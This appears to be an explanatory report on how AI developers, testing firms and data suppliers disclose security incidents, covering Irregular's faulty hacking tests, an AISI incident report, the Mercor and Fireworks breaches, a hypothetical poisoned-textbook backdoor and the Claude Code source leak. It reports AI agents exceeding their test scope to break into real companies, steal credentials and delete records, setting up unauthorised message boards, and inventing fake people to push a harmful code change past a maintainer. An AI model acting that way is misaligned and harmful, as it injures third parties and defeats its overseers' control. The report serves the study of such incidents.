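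If that is right, OpenAI had known about the posts for at least two months when it published its account of the incident. Blumenthal asked why it had not disclosed them, and whether it had given METR and Redwood any data about the site. METR's study hints at such activity in a footnote, where several researchers say the models had regularly set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. The agreed scope kept the team from pursuing this, so it never reached the material and no redaction was needed.

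Because the agents' messages were on a public website, OpenAI could not treat them as trade secrets. The researchers needed no permission to quote them and had no contract that let OpenAI review what they wrote. In its technical report, OpenAI had illustrated the agents' messages in training with a "hypothetical example", an invented web address containing a question and an answer. The German site had thousands of real examples. It did not include the agents' private reasoning or the instructions they had received, so the researchers still depended on OpenAI for those.

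## The testing firm Irregular: one failure, several clients

OpenAI held most of the evidence about the Hugging Face attack and could largely decide how much to show. In another group of incidents that became public the same summer, several companies each held part of the evidence. Irregular, a start-up in Tel Aviv, runs hacking tests on unreleased models for competing developers. Some of its test environments had internet access they should not have had. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google went online and broke into real systems.

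The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden text. For one exercise, Irregular invented a target company and failed to notice that its name matched a real internet domain. Some models went online and attacked the real company. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes this case and two others. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. In the other, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

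### Who disclosed what

Anthropic began to search its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. It found three incidents by the next day and notified Irregular and the victims on 27 July. Until then, neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed the open connection, and the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the break-ins. The public learned of the incidents in stages:

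| Date in 2026 | Company | What it disclosed | How it described the victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Anthropic | Three incidents, the earliest from April | Three organisations |
| 4 August | OpenAI | One incident, which Irregular had reported to it on 29 July | "A real website" |
| First week of August | Meta | One incident | A "third-party service" |
| 14 August | Irregular | An analysis of one faulty test, with no total | A little-known domain and a site with a similar name |
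| 9 September | Anthropic | A fourth incident, from January | Third parties |
| By 19 September | Google | Break-ins from May | Three companies |

Irregular was in the best position to know the full extent of the problem, but it disclosed the least about it. On 7 August, Martin asked the company whether the publicly known clients were the only ones affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). A spokesperson replied that the investigation was ongoing and that they could not "go into further details", but said there were "no current open issues".

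At least one more client, Google, was affected. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Irregular ran the test and that Google confirmed the incident only after The Wall Street Journal had reported it. The Gemini models reportedly took no information from the three companies. Until then, Google had been one of the few AI labs that had not disclosed a security lapse, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026).

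That makes the timing of Irregular's own account look odd. Irregular writes in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it waited for "public comments from all relevant customers" out of respect for their processes, but Google had made no such comment. Irregular may not yet have found Google's case, since its audit was still under way. But it also writes that the timing let "some of the relevant parties" complete their disclosures, which would fit a client that had not finished its own. Reporters already had a clue, because ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* had pointed out in August that Irregular's website listed Google as a customer.

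The headline of TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) accuses Google of keeping the matter quiet for months. The break-ins happened four months before Google confirmed them, but it is unclear when Google learned of them. OpenAI learned of its own case only on 29 July, and Google may have learned no earlier.

### Unnamed victims and an unknown total

Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Irregular did not name the organisations that the models broke into. Anthropic's spokesperson declined to identify them when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) covered the story. Anthropic also held back most of its transcripts "to protect the organizations affected". It promised to publish one transcript, from the PyPI attack, with light redactions, and released it with its September report. OpenAI gave no reason for leaving out its victim's name.

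There was a good security reason to withhold the names at first. Irregular says the domain that matched its invented company lacked several common protections, and that most of the leading models could easily exploit it. Criminals who knew the name could have done the same. Anthropic was still trying to reach its third victim when it published. Once a victim has repaired its systems, this reason largely disappears, although the victim may still want to avoid publicity.

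Without names, readers cannot tell how many organisations were victims. Anthropic and OpenAI each describe a model that attacked a real site with the same name as the fictional target. Irregular says that the incident involved "a few of our customers", so one company was probably attacked by models from at least two developers, though neither developer says so. In July Anthropic reported that Claude had taken credentials from this company and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In September it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

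Irregular and Anthropic also count the incidents differently. Irregular argues that the disclosures concern one underlying issue, which "originated from a single evaluation scenario", rather than materially separate incidents. Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. Irregular may mean only that the incidents shared a network fault, but it does not say how many of its tests had that fault. The only figure it gives is that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, and it does not say how many simulations it ran.

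In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward said, "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader." That is a fair criticism of the missing dates and totals. The Record also faults Irregular for not saying whether it had notified the third parties, which is less fair because Irregular says twice that they received notice, though not from whom or when.

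The most useful missing fact is why the connection was open. Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" between itself and Irregular, and OpenAI refers to a misconfiguration. Irregular argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, and promises to document each test's set-up more clearly. Irregular may have left some connections open on purpose while its clients assumed otherwise, but none of the companies has confirmed this. Other testing firms would need to know the reason to avoid the same mistake. It would be a poor candidate for a trade secret, because a competitor could hardly make money from it. Neither Irregular nor the two developers cite trade secrecy in their posts.

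### What a tester may reveal under its contracts

Irregular's contracts with its clients are not public, so one can only infer what part they played. Irregular did not cite a contract in its post or in the replies Martin reports. But confidentiality agreements tend to follow a common pattern across industries. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer from the start, hires Calder, an invented testing firm, to examine Finch-3 before its release.

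Calder would normally promise to keep secret any non-public information it receives from Larkfield, and to use it only for the tests. That would cover Finch-3's existence, outputs and results. Such agreements usually exclude information that is already public, or that the recipient already knew, worked out independently or lawfully obtained from someone else. The promise is often mutual, in which case Larkfield would also have to protect Calder's test designs.

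The party that supplied the information can usually consent to its release. Larkfield may publish Finch-3's results, but Calder needs Larkfield's written permission to publish them. Calder may describe its own network. After an incident, though, the two companies' information is hard to separate. Calder's network logs show what Finch-3 did, and Larkfield's transcripts show how Calder had set up the test. Each company may need the other's consent before it can publish a full account.

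Confidentiality agreements normally allow disclosure that a law, court or regulator requires. The recipient often has to warn the other party first, where the law allows, so that the other party can object or ask for confidential treatment. The exception does not cover voluntary disclosure, so Calder could not rely on it to answer a reporter.

Standard forms contain little about whether a tester may warn its other clients. Calder could tell those clients that its network had been open to the internet between two dates, because that is a fact about Calder. Its position is less clear if Larkfield discovered the fault and reported it in confidence, because Calder would then be using Larkfield's information to help Larkfield's competitors. A short clause allowing the tester to tell other clients about faults in its own systems would remove the doubt.

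Irregular warned another client, OpenAI, two days after it heard from Anthropic. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular also told it about related incidents involving other labs, but OpenAI does not say whether Irregular named them. Whatever Irregular's contracts contain, they did not prevent this warning. It is unclear when Irregular warned Meta and Google.

METR, another tester that works with several developers, sorts company data into four levels of sensitivity in a post about attacks on its own systems (METR, 2026). It puts a developer's "internal incidents" in the highest level, together with model architectures, training processes and release dates. METR showed the post to several AI companies before publication and made minor changes to the wording.

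That post also shows what a tester can publish about its own mistakes. In March 2026 an intruder stole a METR key for public models and used about $600,000 in credits over three weeks. METR explains how a flaw in a researcher's app exposed the key and why nobody noticed the extra usage. METR says it alerted the affected developer but does not name it.

### The case for secrecy, and its cost

Developers have good reasons to insist on confidentiality. Irregular tests models shortly before release, typically over 48 to 72 hours, so the date of a test may reveal when a developer plans to launch. Developers also give testers versions of their models with reduced safeguards. If Calder were free to discuss Finch-3 with its other clients, Larkfield might test the model only in-house. It would then lose an independent check and tests it could not have built itself. Anthropic gives the variety of tests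 as one reason to use outside partners.

These arguments justify silence about the model, but not about an open connection in the tester's network. A tester with few clients may find it hard to discuss the connection without discussing the model. On 7 August the public knew of three affected clients. If Irregular had told Martin that there were four, reporters could have asked each company on its published customer list whether it was affected. That may explain the refusal, though refusing also made people suspect that there were more.

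It is harder to show that secrecy left anyone exposed to the fault. The first known incident was in January, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other companies' systems. Irregular did not notice the problem for the next six months, so a different contract would not have led it to warn anyone during that time. Irregular says it resolved the issue before 30 July. Anthropic publicly named Irregular that day, which gave every other client a reason to check its records. After that, the main effect of the silence was that the public learned of Google's case about seven weeks later than Anthropic's.

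Irregular's other clients learned of the failure quickly because Anthropic chose to search its records, told Irregular and then published its findings. A developer that preferred to avoid attention could have asked Irregular to keep the discovery confidential. Irregular would then have had to choose between its duty to that client and warning the others. No contract entitled the victims of the other clients' models to be told.

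Legal liability is another plausible reason for Irregular's caution, besides confidentiality. Breaking into a computer system can be a crime, and the victims might sue. Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did not respond when Martin asked whether any victim was considering legal action or whether law enforcement had contacted them. A lawyer might well have recommended silence even if Irregular had signed no confidentiality agreement.

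The companies have since proposed changes, mostly to the tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to isolate their environments, check them before each evaluation, tell models what is out of bounds and monitor them in real time. None of these practices requires a tester to tell its other clients, or the public, about a fault. OpenAI promised clearer notification processes, and Irregular wants companies to agree in advance on how to share evidence such as transcripts.

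Anthropic has also given METR broader access than OpenAI gave it for six days of visits. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with the investigators. But Anthropic can open only its own records, so METR would also need the cooperation of Irregular and every other affected client to examine the whole fault.

### The AI Security Institute's own report

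On 28 July, the day after Anthropic alerted Irregular, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered an incident in one of its own hacking tests. AISI, a government body that examines advanced models, had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools. Its staff noticed unusual traffic and stopped the runs within about an hour. AISI published its findings a week later.

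AISI's *Incident Report* gives the basic facts that Irregular's post lacks. AISI made 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. It attributes 17 of the actions to Mythos 5 and two, both from a single run, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI also gives the number of runs for each of these models, so readers can calculate that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35.

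In the worst behaviour AISI describes, an agent proposed a harmful change to a public open-source program, then invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. AISI names GitHub, the site where this happened, but not the project or the maintainer. It also admits that some of its prompts wrongly led agents to believe they could not solve the task without going beyond its scope, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

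OpenAI published its own account of the AISI incident on 4 August. It describes the two actions by its model and attributes the rest to models from "another lab", without naming Anthropic or giving a reason. The two companies' models had interacted indirectly, because GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub access token that the other lab's agent had left in public. Each developer could describe only part of that sequence from its own model's records, but AISI had run both models and could describe all of it.

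AISI has no commercial clients to protect, but it depends on developers to switch off their filters for its tests, so it too has a reason to stay on good terms with them. Its report was also easier to write than Irregular's would have been. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, whereas models in Irregular's tests had taken credentials and data. Both models AISI named were already publicly known, so naming them revealed no launch plans. Irregular could still have published the dates its tests were online, how many runs went wrong and why the connection was open, without naming a client or describing an unreleased model.

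## Breaches at data suppliers, and the terms of training data licences

A data supplier may learn what a developer wants its next model to do well long before that model exists, whereas a testing firm sees the model shortly before launch. Mercor, a start-up in San Francisco, hires doctors, lawyers, engineers and writers to produce training data to order. Its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, so its systems held the plans of several direct competitors when hackers broke into them in late March 2026.

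### What Mercor and its customers disclosed

The hackers gained access through LiteLLM, free software that connects applications to AI services. A group called TeamPCP used a LiteLLM maintainer's stolen credentials to publish two malicious versions, which collected passwords and access keys from the systems that installed them. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), the malicious versions were online for about 40 minutes.

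Lapsus$, an extortion gang, then claimed to hold as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data, including 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and roughly three terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents. The gang also posted samples, which appeared to include Slack messages, internal tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

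That list does not include customers' training data as a separate item, but the listed material could still contain it, because text takes up little space and staff discuss projects in Slack. Nolan wrote that reports of hackers taking customers' datasets and details of customers' secret projects were unconfirmed. The Next Web, relaying WIRED, wrote that the breach "may have exposed" developers' data selection methods, labelling instructions and training strategies. The evidence that developers lost valuable secrets is therefore weaker than the headlines suggested.

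Mercor confirmed the breach around 1 April, called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected, and said that outside experts were investigating. It did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the gang's claims, or immediately reply to similar questions from Smalley for *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*. Even so, SANS ISC (2026), a security research centre, counted Mercor as the first organisation to officially acknowledge that TeamPCP's campaign had hit it.

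Mercor (2026) announced on 25 June that its investigation was complete. The same day it sent contractors a *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), telling them that the incident had affected their personal information and offering credit monitoring. US state laws require companies to notify people in this position, but do not require a company to tell the public that it has lost a customer's instructions for training a model.

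The customers disclosed even less. A Meta spokesperson confirmed an investigation and a pause in the company's work with Mercor. OpenAI said it was investigating but had not stopped its projects. Bindley (2026) reported in The Wall Street Journal in April that Anthropic declined to comment and OpenAI did not respond. None of the four developers said in the April coverage which of its projects the breach had affected.

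By July, Mercor had lost Meta as a customer because of the breach, according to Dina (2026) in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*. But its business survived. Its revenue for the first half of the year rose 70% to $614 million, and about 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models, according to a Chinese report by 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. A supplier that depends so heavily on a few secretive customers has a strong commercial reason to let them decide what is said about a breach.

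### Several secrets with several owners

A Chinese-language feature, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), describes what Mercor's contractors make. A woman it calls Katya joined a project in which several hundred people wrote questions that users might ask a chatbot, then wrote an ideal answer to each question and a detailed list of criteria for judging answers. Managers referred to the customer only as "the client" and did not tell Katya whose model she was training or what the project was for.

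A full account of a theft from such a project would reveal several things that the parties want to hide:

- **The dataset.** A competitor could train on the questions and answers directly. The customer paid for them and would normally own them.
- **The task instructions and criteria.** These show what the customer counts as a good answer, and often which weaknesses it is trying to fix. Ownership may be split if the supplier designed the format and the customer supplied the content.
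- **The customer's identity.** People may know that a developer uses Mercor without knowing which projects it ordered.
- **The purchase itself.** An order for thousands of worked tax returns suggests a tax product, even if nobody outside sees a single return.

Mercor could not list the affected projects without exposing its customers' plans. A customer could reveal its own plans, but a useful description of its project might also expose Mercor's methods. Privacy law separately protects the contractors' interest in their interviews and identity documents, whatever the companies agree.

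Secrecy can still matter after a gang puts stolen files up for auction, because the files can remain trade secrets until they spread through the industry, and a competitor could not lawfully buy them. Stolen files can also be hard to interpret. If a folder is labelled only with a code name, publicly stating that it belonged to Meta would make it more useful to Meta's competitors.

Mercor's silence left press coverage relying on the hackers' figures. The Next Web wrote that Mercor itself had "found" about four terabytes exposed, then attributed the contents to court filings and the hackers' claims. Mercor could have said how many customers had lost project material and whether it had told them all. It has so few large customers that the number might have led reporters to guess at names, but it would not have revealed anyone's training methods.

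Lawsuits gave both sides another reason for caution. By late April, contractors had filed at least seven class actions. Among other things, plaintiffs alleged that Mercor trained its clients' models on materials that other companies might own. Mercor disputed the lawsuits' claims and called them speculative. If that allegation were true, a developer that described its stolen dataset could be admitting that it had used someone else's property. It might then stay silent on legal advice rather than to protect a trade secret.

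### The Fireworks AI breaches

Fireworks AI, which runs openly available models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two break-ins in October 2026. Several of its customers described the consequences more fully than Mercor's customers had. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that Fireworks discovered the first break-in on 6 October. In the second, intruders attacked a cloud provider on 23 October and reached Fireworks' development machines through it the next day.

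Fireworks issued a fuller notice on 9 November, reporting that the attackers had obtained billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". The "secrets" are passwords and access keys. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026) links that loss to the first break-in, while *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (Cornelißen, 2026) links it to the second. Affected customers could ask Fireworks which is right. Other companies would also want to know, because stolen staff credentials and a compromised cloud provider call for different defences.

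An attacker copied material that Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, was permitted to use for training. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* explains that Fireworks exposed a key to storage that the two companies shared. The attacker used the key to copy records of coding sessions, mostly from 2025. Some records contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove, and the attacker used these to get into other Cursor systems. On 29 October the attacker replaced copies of a popular extension with malicious ones, which at most 5,000 users may have received.

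Notion, which makes workplace software, published a timeline in *Fireworks AI incident* (2026). On 2 November Fireworks told Notion that attackers had accessed a small dataset, which turned out to contain only synthetic test data. On 6 November Fireworks warned that customer data might be involved, and on 9 November Notion contacted the affected customers, who made up less than 1% of its workspaces. The attackers had copied transcripts of these customers' AI chats.

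Notion also revealed a term of its contract. Cornelißen quotes Notion's help page, where the company explains that Fireworks had promised to keep no data but that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used". If the two companies had a confidentiality clause, it evidently did not stop Notion from disclosing this. The disclosure helped Notion's customers, who had relied on the promise, but it also put the blame on Fireworks, and a company has less reason to publish a term it broke itself.

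Uber learned on 9 October that hackers had reached its data at Fireworks, a company that runs AI models. Its notices to US states in November referred to Fireworks only as a third-party provider, according to Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (2026). TechCrunch identified Fireworks and Uber then confirmed it, according to Stan's *Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI* (2026). The notices listed 7,870 people in three states. Nobody has explained why Fireworks held drivers' licence details. Uber referred other questions to Fireworks, which did not answer TechCrunch's specific questions.

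These cases probably differ from the Mercor case mainly in who needed a warning. Cursor, Notion and Uber had to warn users, customers or drivers who could be harmed, and Cursor's users had to remove malicious software. In the Mercor breach, Meta and OpenAI mainly risked exposure of their own secrets, and Mercor was responsible for notifying the contractors.

### What a training data licence contains

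Mercor's customers order new data, but a developer that wants existing books, articles or posts needs a training data licence from the rights holder, or licensor. Some terms of these licences are public because US securities law requires companies with publicly traded shares to file their important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The companies may redact terms that they treat as confidential and that are not material to investors, but they must mark each redaction.

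Even a summary of licence terms can be informative. When Reddit prepared to sell shares in February 2024, it disclosed data licensing deals worth $203 million in total, lasting two to three years, but not what each customer paid. The drug developer Recursion disclosed in 2023 that it would pay Tempus, a health data company, up to $160 million over five years, partly for patient data to train models on. A deal of that size matters to Recursion's investors, but a much larger buyer could sign a similar one without having to disclose it.

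For incident reports, the clauses on secrecy and security matter more than the price. Suppose that Larkfield, the invented developer, gets its medical textbooks from an invented publisher, Ostler Press. Their licence might contain these usual terms:

1. Neither party may reveal the price, the list of titles or the other terms.
2. Larkfield must encrypt the files and limit access to staff who need them.
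3. Larkfield must tell Ostler within 72 hours if someone obtains the files without permission.
4. Neither party may use the other's name publicly without written consent.
5. Either party may disclose what the law requires, after warning the other where the law allows.

Clause 1 protects both sides. Ostler does not want its next customer to know what Larkfield paid, and the list of titles might show competitors which medical specialities Larkfield is working on.

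Clause 2 could make Larkfield reluctant to be candid. If the intruder found the textbooks unencrypted, an honest public report would be an admission that Larkfield had broken the contract. Ostler's lawyers could quote the report in a demand for compensation.

The warning under clause 3 goes only to Ostler. Larkfield has no right to hear about a leak at another developer that uses the same books, and Ostler has no duty to pass on what Larkfield tells it. In a contract for made-to-order data, the supplier would have most of the security and notice duties, because it holds the developer's secrets.

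Clause 4 may bind Larkfield even if everyone already knows about the deal. Clause 5, like the exception in a tester's agreement, would not cover a blog post that Larkfield wrote because other developers needed to know.

### A poisoned textbook

Suppose Larkfield finds that Finch-3 recommends a dangerous dose of a heart drug whenever a question contains a certain odd phrase. Larkfield's engineers trace the fault to 60 pages that someone altered before Ostler delivered the books. Tampering with training data to change how a model behaves is called data poisoning. Two other developers have licensed the same files.

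| Recipient | What Larkfield could reveal | What would hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| Ostler | The altered pages, the phrase and the effect | Little, though it can keep its training methods to itself |
| A regulator | Everything that the law requires it to report | Clause 5 does not cover a voluntary report, which may need Ostler's consent |
| The other two licensees | A general warning, if it knows who they are | Clauses 1 and 4 forbid it to name Ostler or the titles |
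| The public | That it found poisoned text in licensed medical data, and how to test for it | The same clauses, and the risk that someone will use the phrase before others have fixed their models |

The two other licensees need the details most, but Larkfield may not know who they are. Ostler knows and could warn them the same day. However, it might fear they would demand refunds, and the invented licence doesn't oblige it to say anything. A general public warning about "licensed medical data" might not prompt them to check the right books.

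Larkfield could publish the phrase without naming the publisher so that every developer could test its own models, but attackers could test them too. It would be safer to send the phrase privately to the developers most likely to have used medical textbooks and publish it later. If the phrase appears only in Ostler's books, even this approach might identify the source, and Ostler could complain that Larkfield had broken clause 1.

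The incident would be easier to handle if the intruder had only copied the books from Larkfield. The other licensees' files would still be sound, and Ostler would be the party that most needed to know. Larkfield could tell the public that licensed textbooks had been copied, without naming them, and readers would miss little they could act on.

The parties could avoid much of the difficulty over poisoning by adding a clause that requires Ostler to warn all its licensees about corrupted files, and lets Larkfield warn them if Ostler fails to act within a few days. The warning would need to identify the files, but would not need to reveal the price or what Larkfield was using them for.

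### How little developers publish about their data

Even without an incident, most developers reveal little about where their data comes from. Stanford's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. In the December 2025 edition, the average across 13 companies was about 41 points, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Training data was among the subjects the companies disclosed least about. A California law, which xAI has challenged in court, now requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

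Because developers publish so little about their training data, an incident report that named a stolen or poisoned dataset could be the first public confirmation that a developer used it. The report might then lead to copyright claims, or questions from other suppliers about prices, unrelated to the incident. A developer that had already listed its data sources would risk less by naming the affected one.

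No AI developer appears to have publicly cited a training data licence as its reason for withholding details of an incident. Licences may seldom be the obstacle, or developers may avoid mentioning them because that would reveal that a licence exists. The silence of Mercor's customers is consistent with either explanation, and with ordinary legal caution. The claim that licences suppress incident details therefore rests mostly on the usual terms of such contracts rather than on documented examples. A developer could easily provide better evidence by stating that a contract prevents it from naming a supplier, without identifying the supplier or what it sold.

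## Stolen or leaked code and model weights

A developer that loses only its own code or designs needs no supplier's consent to tell the public. It may still keep the incident private, as OpenAI did with an intrusion in 2023.

### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI's executives told employees at a meeting that April and informed the board, but did not tell the public or the FBI.

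The New York Times made the incident public about fifteen months later, citing two people familiar with it. Reuters' *OpenAI's internal AI details stolen in 2023 breach, NYT reports* (2024) dates the story to 4 July 2024. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), a reprint of the Times article, reports that the executives kept silent partly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not regard the theft as a national security matter, since they took the hacker for a private person and knew of no link to any foreign state.

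Neither reason is about intellectual property. The first resembles the reasoning behind breach notification laws, which cover personal data but not a company's own designs. The second relied on the executives' own judgement of who the hacker was, and they didn't ask the FBI to check it. Even if they were right that the hacker was a private individual, that person could still have sold what was stolen.

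Some employees disagreed with how OpenAI was handling security. After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. He later said that OpenAI had fired him for leaking other information and that the dismissal was politically motivated. OpenAI denied that his concerns led to his departure and disputed his description of its security. It said it had addressed the incident and told the board about it before he joined.

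The Times article does not explain how the hacker got in, which is what other developers would most have wanted to know. OpenAI could have described this in a sentence or two without repeating anything its employees had written in the forum. Trade secrecy would have justified withholding the contents of the discussions, but not the fact that they were stolen.

### The Claude Code leak

Anthropic could not keep its own leak secret, because it had published the material itself. On 31 March 2026 it released version 2.1.88 of Claude Code, its AI coding assistant, on npm, a public registry for downloading software. The package included a source map, a debugging file that links the compact code users run to the readable code programmers wrote. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the file pointed to an archive of the full source on Anthropic's cloud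 storage. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the archive contained nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines of code. A security researcher, Chaofan Shou, soon noticed, and within hours others had copied the code to GitHub, a site where programmers share their work.

Anthropic confirmed the leak the same day and called it "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". It said the release had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, the leak did not include the weights of any Claude model. It exposed the "harness", the software that surrounds the model, provides instructions for using other tools and sets some of the model's limits. The code also contained unreleased features and pointed to a forthcoming model called Capybara, which Fortune had already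 read about in a separate set of nearly 3,000 exposed files.

The difference between a packaging mistake and a breach matters to customers, who want to know whether an intruder is inside Anthropic's systems, but not to competitors, who can read the code either way.

Anthropic did explain the basic cause. PiunikaWeb (2026) quotes Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny, who wrote that the release process had "a few manual steps" and that the team had got one of them wrong. He said Anthropic was adding automation and more checks. Roy Paz, a researcher at the security firm LayerX, told Fortune that someone seemed to have taken a shortcut around the normal safeguards. Anthropic denied this. Neither account explains why no later check caught a debugging file of about 60 megabytes, even though an early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025.

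Other developers could protect themselves without that explanation. Anyone who had downloaded the package could see the source map in it, and any company that publishes on npm could check its own packages for the same mistake.

### Copyright after secrecy fails

A trade secret claim may survive an accidental release for a short time. The Defend Trade Secrets Act also covers people who use a secret that they know they have through an accident or mistake. But the Act doesn't protect information once it is generally known, and people were making thousands of copies of Claude Code.

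Anthropic turned to copyright, which protects both published and unpublished works. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, a copyright owner can send a takedown notice to a website that hosts an unauthorised copy. No judge examines the claim first. Most sites comply because removing the copy promptly protects them from liability.

GitHub responded by disabling more than 8,100 repositories (project folders), most of them forks, which are copies that other users had made of an existing repository. According to PiunikaWeb, GitHub disabled the whole network of forks because it contained more than 100 and Anthropic had stated that most of them infringed as much as the original. This also disabled forks of Anthropic's own public repository, which contained no leaked code. Cherny said this was unintentional. Anthropic narrowed its request within hours to one repository and 96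 forks, according to Jenkins (2026), in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*. The figure in that title is the number of repositories rather than notices.

A takedown notice shows readers that stolen or leaked files are genuine, because the owner has to identify the material and assert rights in it. GitHub publishes the notices it receives, including one from Anthropic about Claude Code that it applied to 15 repositories (GitHub, 2025).

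Copyright protects the text of a program but not the ideas and methods in it. The Korean developer Sigrid Jin used OpenAI's Codex overnight to rewrite the core of Claude Code in another programming language, Python, and published the result as Claw-Code. Jenkins doubts that the rewrite counts as an independent work, but no court has ruled on it. She also sees a problem with Anthropic's own copyright claim, because Claude Code reportedly wrote about 90% of its own source and American copyright law requires a human author. A developer that publicizes how much of its code AI writes may therefore give defendants an argument against its copyright claims.

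The takedowns probably did little harm to other defenders, since nobody needed Anthropic's source to understand the mistake. They would matter more if leaked code contained a dangerous flaw and the owner used copyright to stop researchers from examining it.

### Why admitting weak security is risky

Suppose that Larkfield learns that a competitor has obtained Finch-3's training method from the intruder. Larkfield's interest in secrecy now conflicts with everyone else's interest in the facts:

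1. Larkfield sues the competitor and has to prove that it took reasonable measures to keep the method secret.
2. The competitor's lawyers find Larkfield's public report, which admits that its job scheduler stored access tokens in plain text.
3. They argue that a company with such poor security had no trade secret to steal. If the court agrees, Larkfield loses the trade secret claim, even though the intruder plainly broke in.
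4. Larkfield's lawyers foresee this before publication and reduce the admission to "an intruder gained unauthorised access".
5. Another developer stores its tokens the same way, learns nothing from the report and remains open to the same attack.

The law gives Larkfield's lawyers little help in judging which admissions are safe. In *"Reasonable [Cybersecurity] Measures" for Digital Trade Secrets*, Sachdev (2025) notes that the federal statute does not define reasonable measures, and that what counts as reasonable keeps changing with the technology. *Reasonable Measures for Protecting Trade Secrets*, a guide by the law firm Winston & Strawn, reports that courts dismissed claims for lack of such measures in 11% of the disputed trade secret cases it analysed, which were filed from 2009 to 2018.

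Some of the owners who lost had been very careless. In *Arkeyo, LLC v. Cummins Allison Corporation* (2017), Arkeyo had left its software on its own website for fifteen months, on a page called "new_software". Anyone who guessed the address could download everything, including installation instructions. Arkeyo had used no password or encryption and had not marked the files as confidential. Judge Brody refused to order a former partner to stop using the software, though she noted that the law "does not require perfection".

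Anthropic would be in a better position after the Claude Code leak than Arkeyo, because it withdrew the package quickly and had never meant to post the source. The earlier leak would count against Anthropic, since a court might ask why the company had not added an automatic check in 2025.

A court can also refuse to protect information that its owner never published. In 2019 a federal judge in Illinois refused a grinding-wheel maker an injunction to protect its price, customer and supplier files. The judge found that the company's data security was not "reasonably consistent with its claim that the information at issue was valuable" (quoted in Grimes, 2019, *Federal Court Rules That Companies Must Adequately Protect Their Information*). On that reasoning, the more valuable a developer says its model is, the better its security has to be.

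The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, is a closer test because it concerned a theft of AI secrets from a large developer. Ding took documents about the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers while setting up a company in China. His lawyers argued that Google had not taken reasonable measures to protect the secrets, saying that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the files and that Google's confidentiality labels were incoherent. According to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026), the jury took three hours to convict Ding on all seven counts of trade secret theft and all seven of economic espionage.

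The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reports that the judge later threw out the espionage convictions, because of doubts about whether prosecutors had proved an intent to benefit the Chinese government, but let the theft convictions stand. Google's security had been imperfect. Ding copied files for about a year, and Google locked him out of its network only in late 2023, after it learned that he had presented his company to investors in China.

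However, the jury found 97 of the 112 alleged trade secrets unproved, according to the defence's motion for a new trial, which MLex's *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial* (2026) quotes. The jury may have considered Google's protection of some of them too weak, or it may have doubted that the information was secret or valuable.

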